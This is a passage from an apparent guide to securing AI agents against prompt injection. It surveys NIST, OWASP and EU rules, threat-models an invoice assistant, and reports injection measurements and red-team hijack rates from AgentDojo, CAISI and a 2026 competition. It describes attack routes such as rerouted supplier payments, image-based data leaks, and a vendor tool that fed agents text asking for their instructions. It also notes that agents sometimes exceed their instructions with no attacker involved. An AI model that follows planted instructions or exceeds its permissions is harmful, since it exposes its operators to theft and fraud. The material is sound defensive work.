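NIST does say what to do in SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls for information systems in general. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that whoever prepares an overlay can select controls, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance for implementers, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, a control might require an organisation to review accounts at an interval it chooses, and an overlay could set that interval for accounts that agents use.

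NIST says it starts from SP 800-53 because many organisations already apply its controls and have people and procedures for checking them. It also considers that much of the risk to an AI system can be managed with methods like those used for other software. This approach puts an agent under the same kinds of controls as a payroll program, with accounts, permissions and logs, before anyone considers what is specific to language models.

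The overlays are late. NIST first hoped to issue a draft for one use case early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out a series of five publications, numbered NISTIR 8605. NIST planned to release drafts of an overview and a volume on predictive AI by the end of June 2026, followed by volumes on generative AI and on AI developers. The last planned volume, NISTIR 8605D, covers single agents and groups of agents. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027.

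In early December 2026, NIST's project page for its SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems had an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI but no draft of the one for AI agents. A vendor that advertises compliance with "the NIST overlay for AI agents" is citing a document that doesn't exist yet. The vendor may well have applied SP 800-53 itself to its agent, which would be useful, and a buyer can ask which controls it chose and why. Once the overlays are published, organisations outside government can adopt whichever suggestions suit them.

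NIST has meanwhile published on narrower questions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026) continued a NIST series on the identity, authentication and authorisation of agents, which covers how an agent proves which agent it is and how other software determines what the agent is allowed to do. The series is some evidence that NIST's work on agents is heading towards these questions.

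In the same month, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though the agencies note that it may also suit those that deploy them. Its central term, "SI control incident", covers significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The definition excludes hijacking, because an adversary directs it. A company that copies the definition into its own procedures should add hijacking as a separate kind of incident, or its staff may have no category for reporting it.

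### OWASP, Berkeley and the EU AI Act

OWASP gives the most direct advice on access. It lists prompt injection first among its 2025 risks to LLM applications, and its suggested remedies include least privilege and human approval for risky actions. A separate entry, "excessive agency", covers applications with more tools, broader permissions or more freedom to act than they need. There OWASP advises developers to have the system that carries out an action decide whether it is allowed, rather than leave that decision to the model. In December 2025 OWASP published another list, for agentic applications, which begins with the hijacking of an agent's goals. Volunteers from the security industry write these lists, which are not binding.

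The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. It arranges practices for agents under the four functions of the AI RMF, so it suits an organisation that already uses the framework and doesn't want to wait for NIST. The profile is voluntary and has only the authority of the people who wrote it.

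The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants and for judging whether individuals are creditworthy. It would normally cover an agent that ranks candidates by reading their CVs, where an instruction is easy to plant, but not an assistant that pays a company's suppliers. The Act originally applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A provider needs to check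 which date now applies to its system.

Article 15 lists attacks that a provider's measures should address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The list does not name prompt injection, but a planted instruction fits the description of an input designed to make a model err. Providers can choose their measures, provided they suit the circumstances and the risks.

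| Document | Who has to follow it | What it offers on limiting an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 and the Generative AI Profile | Nobody | A way to record component risks and existing controls, and red-teaming for prompt injection |
| AI 100-2 | Nobody | The option of designing on the assumption that injection is possible |
| SP 2400-102 (draft) | Nobody | A classification of attacks on agents, with mitigations |
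| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | Access controls for information systems in general |
| NISTIR 8605D (planned) | Nobody | Nothing so far |
| OWASP's two lists | Nobody | Least privilege, human approval and authorisation outside the model |
| Berkeley's profile | Nobody | Practices for agents under the four AI RMF functions |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | A duty of resilience, with the means left open |

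A customer can make any of the voluntary documents binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The wording then matters a good deal, because a supplier that promises only that it "follows the AI RMF" has committed to a process and to almost nothing about what an agent can do.

No single document in the table covers the whole subject. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes AI 100-2, OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attackers' techniques) for each covering only parts of the problem. Cisco had a reason to find fault with them because it was introducing its own framework, but the table supports the criticism.

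Practitioners fill gaps in NIST's guidance by inference. They read a supplier's email as "third-party data" under MAP 4.1, although the profile's suggestions for that outcome are mostly about training data and intellectual property. They treat the agent as another user or program under SP 800-53, which NIST wrote for information systems before agents existed. They treat NIST's remark that designers "may" plan for injection as a requirement. All three inferences are sensible, but a risk record is more accurate and easier to defend if it gives the company's own reasons for choosing least privilege instead of presenting it as a NIST requirement.

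### The argument for access control

The reasoning behind these inferences has four steps:

1. Nobody can rely on the model to refuse every planted instruction.
2. Filters and detectors miss attacks that someone has adapted to evade them.
3. A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow, provided that software outside the model enforces them.
4. Permissions therefore limit the damage from a hijacking, whatever text caused it.

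The experiments by Nasr and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues support the first step, and so does some theory. In AI 100-2, NIST cites a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, there is a prompt that will trigger the behaviour. Such a prompt therefore still exists after training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it. However, the result doesn't show how an attacker could find the prompt, or whether it would fit in a plausible email about paper supplies.

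In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced another proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents its proof as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. This conclusion differs from that of step 4, but the two are compatible because monitoring shortens the time an attacker has, while permissions limit what the attacker can do in that time.

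Theory as well as experiment supports the second step, too. NIST reports a result that no model-based detector can prevent every impermissible output, and warns that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. These limits apply less to a fixed rule outside the model, such as the output filter in the 500-round campaigns, which is similar to access control.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. That step holds only if we count every permission the agent really has, although it looks true by definition. In EchoLeak, for example, the browser's ability to load images counts as a permission to send data out. An agent that can run commands on a computer has all the permissions its account has there, even if its official list of tools is short. The step also fails if the software that enforces the permissions has a fault, or if the agent can edit the rules that restrict it.

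If the count is complete, the fourth step follows, and simple arithmetic shows its appeal. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose that *n* hostile emails reach the invoice assistant in a year, that each has probability *p* of hijacking it, and that *L* is the largest loss one hijacking can cause given the assistant's permissions. The expected loss for the year is then at most *n* × *p* × *L*.

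If an assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails, each with a probability *p* of one in a thousand of succeeding, and can pay out up to £50,000 before anyone notices, the bound on the expected loss is £50,000. Halving *p* with a better model lowers the bound to £25,000. If the payment program instead caps the assistant's payments at £2,000 over the same period, the bound falls to £2,000. The cap has to apply to the total, because a limit on each payment does little if an attacker can induce the agent to make thirty of them.

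The figures are invented. The company can read *L* from the settings of its own payment program, but it has to estimate *p* by experiment, and that estimate may be out of date as soon as someone thinks of a new attack.

### Whether better models will make the limits unnecessary

Models are improving, and access control has drawbacks. An assistant that can pay only registered suppliers cannot make an urgent payment to a new one, and every approval takes up an employee's time. If training keeps lowering *p*, the restrictions may eventually do more harm than the attacks they prevent. Guo and colleagues' training made a small model much harder for people to attack, and there is no reason to suppose progress has stopped there.

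This objection is right only if *p* is very low. At one chance in a million per email, 1,000 hostile emails would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one hijacking, and a company might accept that. But at one in a thousand, the same 1,000 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

A company also has to know that its *p* is low. NIST notes in AI 100-2 that evaluations may underestimate weaknesses that attackers could exploit if they had more time, resources or luck than the testers, and that evaluations describe a model at only one point in time. The vendor may replace the model next month, but a cap in the payment program will still apply, and an auditor can check the cap without running any attacks.

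Another reason to keep the limits is that agents sometimes exceed their instructions with no attacker involved, so the limits would be useful even for a model that nobody could hijack. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten practices for such cases. A program that blocks payments to unregistered accounts does so whether the request came from a planted instruction or from the model's own mistake.

Better models should still change how tight the limits are. Where a wrong action does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as putting an email in the wrong folder, a model that resists injection may be protection enough. The case for strict limits is strongest where one mistake could cause serious harm or be impossible to undo, because even a rare failure matters there.

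### Harm within the permissions

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that access control blocks actions an agent is never allowed to take, but many attacks ask for actions it takes every day. The dishonest supplier in the register and the buyer with the inflated refund claim both made requests of this kind. The attacks on availability in NIST's taxonomy require no forbidden action, and the chatbot that asked for the user's name used only its ability to hold a conversation.

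Part of the reply is that the cap was only meant to limit the damage. The dishonest supplier can take no more than the cap, and the company knows the supplier's name and bank account, so it is better off than if it had paid a stranger. A cap is most useful when the harm comes in amounts, as with money. It does much less to protect secrets, because an agent that is allowed to send even one customer's record can do the damage by sending it to the wrong address once.

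The limits can also be more specific than a list of tools. For example, a rule can let the assistant pay an invoice only when the supplier, amount and order number all match an open purchase order, rather than letting it make any payment. A similar rule would have caught the inflated refund. Other rules can take account of where information came from, so that an amount found in an email cannot by itself determine what the company pays. With each of these rules, a program makes a decision that would otherwise be left to the model, which persuasive text can influence.

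The method fails when no record outside the model contains the right answer. If an agent has to judge from a buyer's description and photographs whether a damaged item deserves a refund, there is no authorised figure to compare with its decision. A program can cap refunds and a person can review the larger ones, but within the cap the agent will sometimes approve a refund based on a false claim, as human staff do. If the company can't afford those losses, the agent should prepare the case and leave the refund decision to an employee.

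## Identifying where a given agent is exposed

Permissions limit the damage from a hijacking only if someone has counted all of them, and an agent's official list of tools is rarely the full count. The text that could carry an instruction into the context needs the same treatment. A workable order is:

1. List every source of content that can enter the agent's context, and who can write to it.
2. List every tool, credential and data store the agent can reach.
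3. Mark each action as reversible or not, and as internal or outward-facing.
4. Draw the paths from untrusted content to a harmful action.
5. Write each path as a scenario with an attacker, a route, an action and a loss.

No standard prescribes this order, though the vendor Evoke Security (2025) also begins its threat modelling with an inventory and a map of the workflow. People who start with attack scenarios tend to list the attacks they have read about and overlook permissions that nobody remembers granting.

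The invoice assistant shows how the steps work. It reads suppliers' emails and attached invoices, searches an archive of past invoices, looks up purchase orders and keeps notes between sessions, such as which supplier wants a reference number quoted. It also sends email from the accounts address and prepares payments, but the payment program still pays only accounts in the supplier register.

### Who can write what the agent reads

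For each source, the company has to ask who could have put text there, since that is often someone other than the owner. Anyone with the address can write to the accounts mailbox. The invoice archive belongs to the company, but suppliers wrote every invoice in it, so it contains both private data and untrusted content. Staff write the purchase orders, but they may paste in descriptions from a supplier's quotation.

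The inventory should also record what starts the agent. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may need no input from the user. If the invoice assistant processes each email on arrival, the attacker decides when it runs, with no employee watching.

Four kinds of source are easy to leave out.

A tool's description and everything the tool returns enter the agent's context. In early December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had started answering ordinary queries with a 7,153-byte block of English addressed to the AI agent running them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text included requests for the computer's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud described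 this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no sign that any agent complied, and one other user could not reproduce the responses. The connection had a valid certificate, which is good evidence that the text came from Alibaba Cloud but not that an agent should follow it. An inventory of who can write into the agent's context would have missed this case if it listed only strangers and left out the tool's own vendor.

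**Stored memory.** The assistant's notes belong in the inventory twice, because saving a note is an action and reading one brings old text into a new session. Files an agent loads automatically are similar. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a since-fixed flaw in the coding agent Claude Code. A setting hidden in a project's files could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, before the developer had seen the file.

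**Shared documents.** If the assistant consults a price list that twelve colleagues and a freelance buyer can edit, any of the thirteen could insert instructions, and so could anyone whose text they paste in. The file format doesn't protect the agent either. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* covers instructions in images and Word documents as well as web pages, and its demonstration agent ran harmful code from a Word file.

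**Other agents.** A second agent at the company reads couriers' emails and tells the invoice assistant which deliveries have arrived. Everything that agent reads is therefore an indirect source for the assistant. Similarly, if the assistant can ask a purchasing agent to change an order, changing orders belongs on the assistant's list of actions, even though it has no tool for that. Gibney mentions in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that researchers at the security company Forcepoint had already manipulated a chain of agents handling email.

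### What the agent can reach, and what it can undo

The credential behind a tool determines what the agent can do, which may be more than the tool's name suggests or its developer intended. The company gave the assistant its logins by copying an accounts clerk's. A check of those logins shows that the mailbox login can delete email and the payment program's login can edit the supplier register, neither of which the company intended. The second is serious because the register was the company's main protection against paying a stranger.

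Credentials also collect in places people don't think of as part of the agent. Claude Code saves approved commands to a local settings file, and some of those commands include passwords or access keys. Check Point Research scanned about 46,500 published code packages and found that file in 428 of them. Roughly one in 13 of those packages exposed working credentials in the file. Any agent that can read such a file can use whatever permissions the credentials grant.

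The company can now mark each action that could do harm.

| Action | Intended? | Can the company undo it? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | No | Outward |
| Prepare a payment | Yes | Rarely, once the money has left | Outward |
| Save a note | Yes | Yes, if someone finds it | Internal |
| Delete an email | No | For 30 days | Internal |
| Edit the supplier register | No | Yes, until the next payment to that supplier | Internal |

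The table leaves out reading and searching because they do no harm on their own, but they determine how much an attacker could steal through the actions in the first row.

An employee can reverse the internal change in the last row in a minute, but unless someone does so in time, the next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker. It is worth tracing each internal action to the first outward action that depends on it. An action should count as reversible only if somebody would notice it in time to undo it.

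### From paths to scenarios

The assistant reads content from seven sources: email, the archive, purchase orders, text from tools, notes, the price list and messages from the delivery agent. It can take five actions that could do harm. Because all the text enters one context, content from any source might lead to any of these actions, which gives 35 paths.

Writing out 35 scenarios is unnecessary. It is quicker to start with an action and find the route open to the most people, which for this assistant is nearly always email. A second route to the same action needs its own entry only if it avoids a control that would stop the first. For example, a filter on incoming email does not catch injected text in the price list.

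| Scenario | Attacker | Route | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen invoices | Anyone with the mailbox address | An email the assistant reads while answering a question about something else | Searches the archive and emails invoices to an outsider | Suppliers' prices and bank details, permanently |
| Changed bank account | Someone posing as a supplier | An email with an invoice attached | Replaces the supplier's account in the register | Every payment to that supplier until the real one complains |
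| False approval | A dishonest supplier in the register | An invoice stating that a director has agreed to an extra charge | Prepares a payment above the purchase order | The extra charge |
| Fraud passed on | Anyone with the mailbox address | An email | Sends false bank details to customers from the company's own address | Customers' money, and their trust |
| Missing evidence | A supplier in a dispute | An email about the dispute | Deletes earlier emails that agreed a lower price | The company's proof, unless someone restores it within 30 days |
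| Planted note | The freelance buyer | A comment in the price list, which the assistant saves as a note | Prepares later payments at too high a price | Overpayments until someone reads the notes |

Each row should be specific enough for a tester to attempt the attack and for a manager to estimate its cost. "Prompt injection through email" is too vague for either. For the row about the changed bank account, the manager can estimate the cost from the ledger. If the company pays its paper supplier £1,840 a month and the supplier usually takes two months to chase a missing payment, the loss is about £3,680. The loss would be far greater for the company's largest supplier.

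The false approval resembles an attack that has worked in competition. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports on a contest that the computing company ran with the University of California, Berkeley, in which attacking agents faced defending agents across 21 scenarios. One winning attack got an expense bot to accept a faked approval from a vice-president. Another used much the same rhetoric to inflate an industrial order fiftyfold. Many of the 1,433 winning attacks shared forms like this across trades, so a company that needs more scenarios can borrow them from agents that do quite different work.

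### The lethal trifecta

A company with forty agents can't map them all in a week, but two rules of thumb help it decide where to start. The first comes from Willison (2025), who warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, someone who can write to it can try to make it send them the private data.

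The third capability, sending data out, is the easiest to underestimate. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. EchoLeak got data out through an image. A single tool can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's official connector for agents could read private code, read public issue reports written by strangers, and publish proposed changes. Software makers have usually responded to such cases by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison points out that this does not help people who combine tools themselves, because no single supplier controls the combination.

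The invoice assistant fails the test because it has all three elements of the trifecta: access to private data in the archive, exposure to untrusted content in suppliers' emails, and the ability to send data out by email. This combination makes the stolen-invoices scenario possible.

Suppose the company then removes the email tool and closes every other way of sending data out. The assistant now passes, but it can still pay a false invoice, redirect a supplier's payments and delete the emails about a dispute. The trifecta is a rule about data theft, and these harms don't require any data to leave. Even an agent that only tidied files could read a hostile document and delete a whole folder without sending anything out.

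### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers some of what it leaves out. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

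"Change state" means altering something, such as a file, a record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties and can't restart with a fresh context should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Even without its email tool, the invoice assistant has A, B and C, because the broader third property also covers its ability to pay and delete. Meta's example, an email assistant, can comply in three ways. It can read mail only from trustworthy senders, work without access to anything sensitive, or write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message. The first two would defeat the invoice assistant's purpose of handling strangers' invoices, so the company using it is left with restricting C.

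Meta's rule also has a gap. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule's diagram labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) objected that A and C together can do harm even without access to anything sensitive. For example, an agent that sorts photographs in a public gallery, reads visitors' captions and deletes duplicates has no private data and arguably no sensitive system. It complies with the rule, but a hostile caption could still make it delete the gallery. Willison added that an exception for A and C would spoil the rule's simplicity.

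The rule applies "within a session", but saved notes can carry an attack from one session to the next. A fresh context removes the hostile email, but not a note that the assistant saved after reading it. An agent that reads strangers' text on Monday and has access to the payment system on Tuesday satisfies the rule on both days, even though a note saved on Monday can still influence a payment on Tuesday. Stored notes should therefore count as untrustworthy input unless the company knows where each one came from.

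Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it does not address agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an agent's answers. Both rules are more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them, because an agent that passes both may still be able to do serious harm. An agent that fails either rule needs its paths drawn soon.

### How often people try

Each scenario needs some estimate of likelihood. In the bound on expected loss, *n* × *p* × *L*, the inventory gives the company *L*, the largest loss from one hijacking. In 2026, researchers published several measurements relevant to *n*, the number of hostile texts an agent encounters.

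*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) and a Google post from April 2026 both report searches of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three security companies published findings from their own monitoring that year: Palo Alto Networks, through its research team Unit 42, in March; Forcepoint, in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in April; and Check Point, through Check Point Research, in July.

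| Source | How they counted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known phrases, then reviewed the matches | 31,206 matches, of which 15,387 were injections, on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Searched monthly archives for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, then had people check the results | A 32% rise in malicious injections from November 2025 to February 2026, with no totals |
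| Unit 42 | Sorted its own detections by the attacker's apparent aim | 12 cases described; 28.6% of detections sought irrelevant output and 14.2% sought to destroy data |
| Sewani | Looked for trigger phrases on live websites | 10 verified cases, including a $5,000 payment, file deletion and theft of access keys |
| Check Point Research | Measured how often its products flagged long inputs as malicious | A roughly fivefold rise from March to May 2026, to nearly 1% of what it observed |

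Common Crawl supplied 9,676 of the 11,722 pages, a rate of about 8 per million addresses searched. The remaining pages came from two services that index internet-connected machines. These pages can't count towards a rate because the researchers retrieved only results that already matched a phrase. The Common Crawl rate is a lower bound, since the search would miss unusual wording, many injections in other languages and anything behind a login. Agents also don't browse at random, so the rate they encounter may differ. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites and higher rates in categories such as job listings and shopping.

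The five sources partly overlap, so anyone who adds up the published cases will count some of them twice. Unit 42 and Sewani describe the same website, which contains an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. Check Point Research cites Sewani's ten cases and the roughly 15,000 injections from the academic study alongside its own measurements.

How injections are counted also affects how dangerous they appear. Data destruction accounts for 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, but only 157 of the 15,387 injections in the academic study, about 1%, carried destructive commands. A security company's monitoring probably covers more hostile sites than a general archive does. Unit 42's figures also call for some caution, because its text puts attempts to get past content moderation at 9.5% and its chart puts them at 5.5%.

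Sources differ on who is responsible for the injections. Sewani takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Google found mostly individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks, with little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published. The academic study fits Google's reading better. About 80% of the injections it found were in material that the site's own operator had published, and thousands were attempts to protect content or detect bots. Although 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, people copying a popular phrase from one another would also produce that pattern.

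The evidence that attempts are increasing is moderately good. Google repeated one method on successive archives, so the 32% increase it reports is a fair comparison, but it gives no totals, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. Check Point Research infers indirect injection from length, reasoning that attacks hidden in documents and web pages tend to be long. That is plausible, but a user who pastes in a long jailbreak would raise the same figure.

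### Why an attempt is not a success

An injection on a web page causes harm only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, the agent has a tool that can carry out the instruction, and no control stops the action. Even if all four conditions had been met, most of the injections found in 2026 would have done little damage. The most common template in the academic study was a request for random numbers, and only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

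Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow 100 of the injections. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. Small models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials, and closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 (0.6%). In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Injections also succeeded more often when the page arrived as plain text (3.9% of trials across all models) than as HTML (1.1%), probably because HTML preserves the signs that somebody had hidden the passage. With the raw server response, the rate was 0.2%, but about a quarter of those trials failed outright, mostly because the input was too long for the model. An inventory should therefore record the format in which content reaches the model. If the invoice assistant's mail connector strips emails to plain text, it may remove useful evidence that a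 passage was hidden.

Using 0.6% as *p* in the invoice assistant's risk assessment would be a mistake, because the injections were mostly crude, the models only had to write a summary, and nobody adapted the text to a particular target. In Gibney's laboratory test, by contrast, hidden text in an email hijacked an undefended summarizer in every run. Neither result comes from an agent with the assistant's model, tools and instructions.

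These reports include few confirmed victims. Unit 42 found a page with 24 attempts to make an AI system approve a fraudulent advertisement, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertising checker in use. This is mildly reassuring, but a successful injection may leave no obvious trace, so a lack of reported losses is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a crime victims usually notice, such as burglary.

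All the counts of planted text come from the web, whereas the invoice assistant reads email. The company's own mailbox is a better source, because criminals were sending false bank details to accounts departments long before agents existed. Suppose a search finds 14 such emails in the past year. They targeted employees, so they show how often someone tries to redirect the company's payments, not attacks on its agent. The company can still enter 14 a year as a first estimate of attempts for the changed-bank-account scenario, note where the number came from, and leave the success rate blank until someone has tested the assistant.

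## Measuring how often an agent is hijacked

To fill in the success rate for the changed-bank-account scenario, the company has to attack its own assistant many times and count how often the account number in the supplier register changes. The result depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and how many tries they had. In a NIST experiment, the measured rate for one model rose from 11% to 81% when skilled people wrote new attacks for it.

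### The parts of a test

Each trial pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is a legitimate request, such as paying an invoice from a paper supplier. The injection task is the attacker's goal, in this case replacing the supplier's account number. The tester writes an attack, which is text intended to make the agent pursue the injection task, and plants it in an email the agent will read. After the run, the tester checks what the agent did.

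For the invoice assistant, the check can be a short program that compares the register before and after the run. The assistant's reply is poor evidence, because an agent may report a change that failed or make one without mentioning it. Some testers save work by asking a second language model to judge the outcome, but if the judge also reads the planted text, an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

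*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids AI judges for this reason. It is a test environment, since used by NIST and many researchers, that simulates an office suite, a travel agency, a bank and a workspace in the messaging program Slack. Each has invented data and tools that change it. In the bank, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, while the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. A program then inspects the simulated accounts.

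AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 cases: 40 × 6 for the office suite, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank. A rate based on these 629 cases therefore covers only 27 attacker goals, and a model that is weak against one of them will fail in many cases.

Two of AgentDojo's precautions are worth copying. First, AgentDojo recorded a series of tool calls that completes each user task, and used it to plant attacks where the agent would look. If the invoice assistant never opens the hostile email, the trial is no evidence of resistance. Second, AgentDojo can give the agent an injection task as an ordinary request. If the agent fails even then, an attack success rate of 0% shows only that the task was too hard. One travel injection task never succeeded against GPT-4o,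 an OpenAI model from 2024. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did only one of the two, which AgentDojo counted as a failed attack even though either action could harm the user.

### Why one rate is not enough

Suppose the company sets up a copy of its assistant with a fake mailbox, register and payment program. It runs ten typical requests ten times each with no attack. Then it writes 40 hostile emails for the changed-bank-account scenario and runs each email once with each request, for 400 trials. It calculates the same three rates as Debenedetti and colleagues, though the table uses "usefulness" for what they call "utility".

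| Rate | Definition | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness without attack | Share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it | 94 of 100 (94%) |
| Usefulness under attack | Share of trials in which the agent completes the user task with no harmful side effects | 352 of 400 (88%) |
| Attack success rate | Share of trials in which the agent carries out the injection task | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |

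The six hijackings account for only part of the lost usefulness. In another 42 trials, the assistant left the register alone but didn't finish the employee's task. Usually it stopped when it came across the strange email, which leaves genuine invoices unpaid. In AgentDojo, task completion rates for most of the models tested in 2024 were 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

The attack success rate is easy to misread without the other two, because an assistant that refused every request would score 0%, and so might one that was unable to edit the register. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it. That pattern has not held up well in newer models. Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 of them and found a weak tendency for more capable models to be harder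 to hijack, which could easily be due to chance. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models resisted better.

### NIST's experiment of January 2025

In an experiment NIST published in January 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office user tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so that wording that happened to suit a few tasks would not inflate the result.

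The testers wrote the new attacks for the office suite, but the attacks also worked in the other three environments. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the agent's surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither figure applies to an agent in use today. The size of the gap between known and new attacks on the same model is still useful.

CAISI also measured how the success rate changes when an attacker can try again. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. The five injection tasks CAISI chose ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate across these tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

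The second number is lower than it would be if every attack were equally likely to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 57%, the chance of failing 25 times in a row is 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, so the average would have been almost exactly 100%.

The average success rate stopped at 80% because some attacks kept failing. In an invented example with the same averages, four tasks each succeed 71.25% of the time and a fifth never does. The average is 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, when the first four tasks have almost certainly succeeded and the fifth still hasn't. Someone who relied on the 57% average would overestimate the danger of the fifth task and underestimate the danger of the other four.

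CAISI's real results were less clear-cut, but the agent was still hijacked much more often on some tasks than on others. It often followed instructions to download and run a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It seldom completed the large data theft, but such a theft would do so much damage that NIST advises against ignoring it. An average that combines these results with those for sending a harmless email is hard to use for any decision.

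### The 2026 competition

More recent figures come from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked all 13 models at least once. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%.

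The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with public weights, at 4.8%. Competitors eventually succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so even the lowest rate amounted to about 60 successes.

The same data can produce quite different hijacking rates. Competitors could test as many texts as they liked before choosing which attempts to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, and 12.8% of those succeeded. In most scenarios, the published rates also exclude hijackings that were evident from the agent's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its published rate. The higher figure is more useful to a company worried about payments going to criminals, since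 it may care little whether the assistant mentions them.

Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools, 3.13% against agents that operate a screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure, 4.68% to 4.96%, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the attempts were independent, when about 50 people made 88% of them and could reuse whatever had worked before.

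Models also differ in which kinds of task leave them most vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when operating a screen (16.2%) as when calling tools (8.9%), whereas most models that could do both were more vulnerable when calling tools. A buyer who compares models on one kind of task may therefore choose the wrong one for another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by attacking 13 models in AgentDojo through two different routes. It ran them at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output almost the same every time. This makes comparisons cleaner but removes most of the variation that helps an attacker who tries repeatedly.

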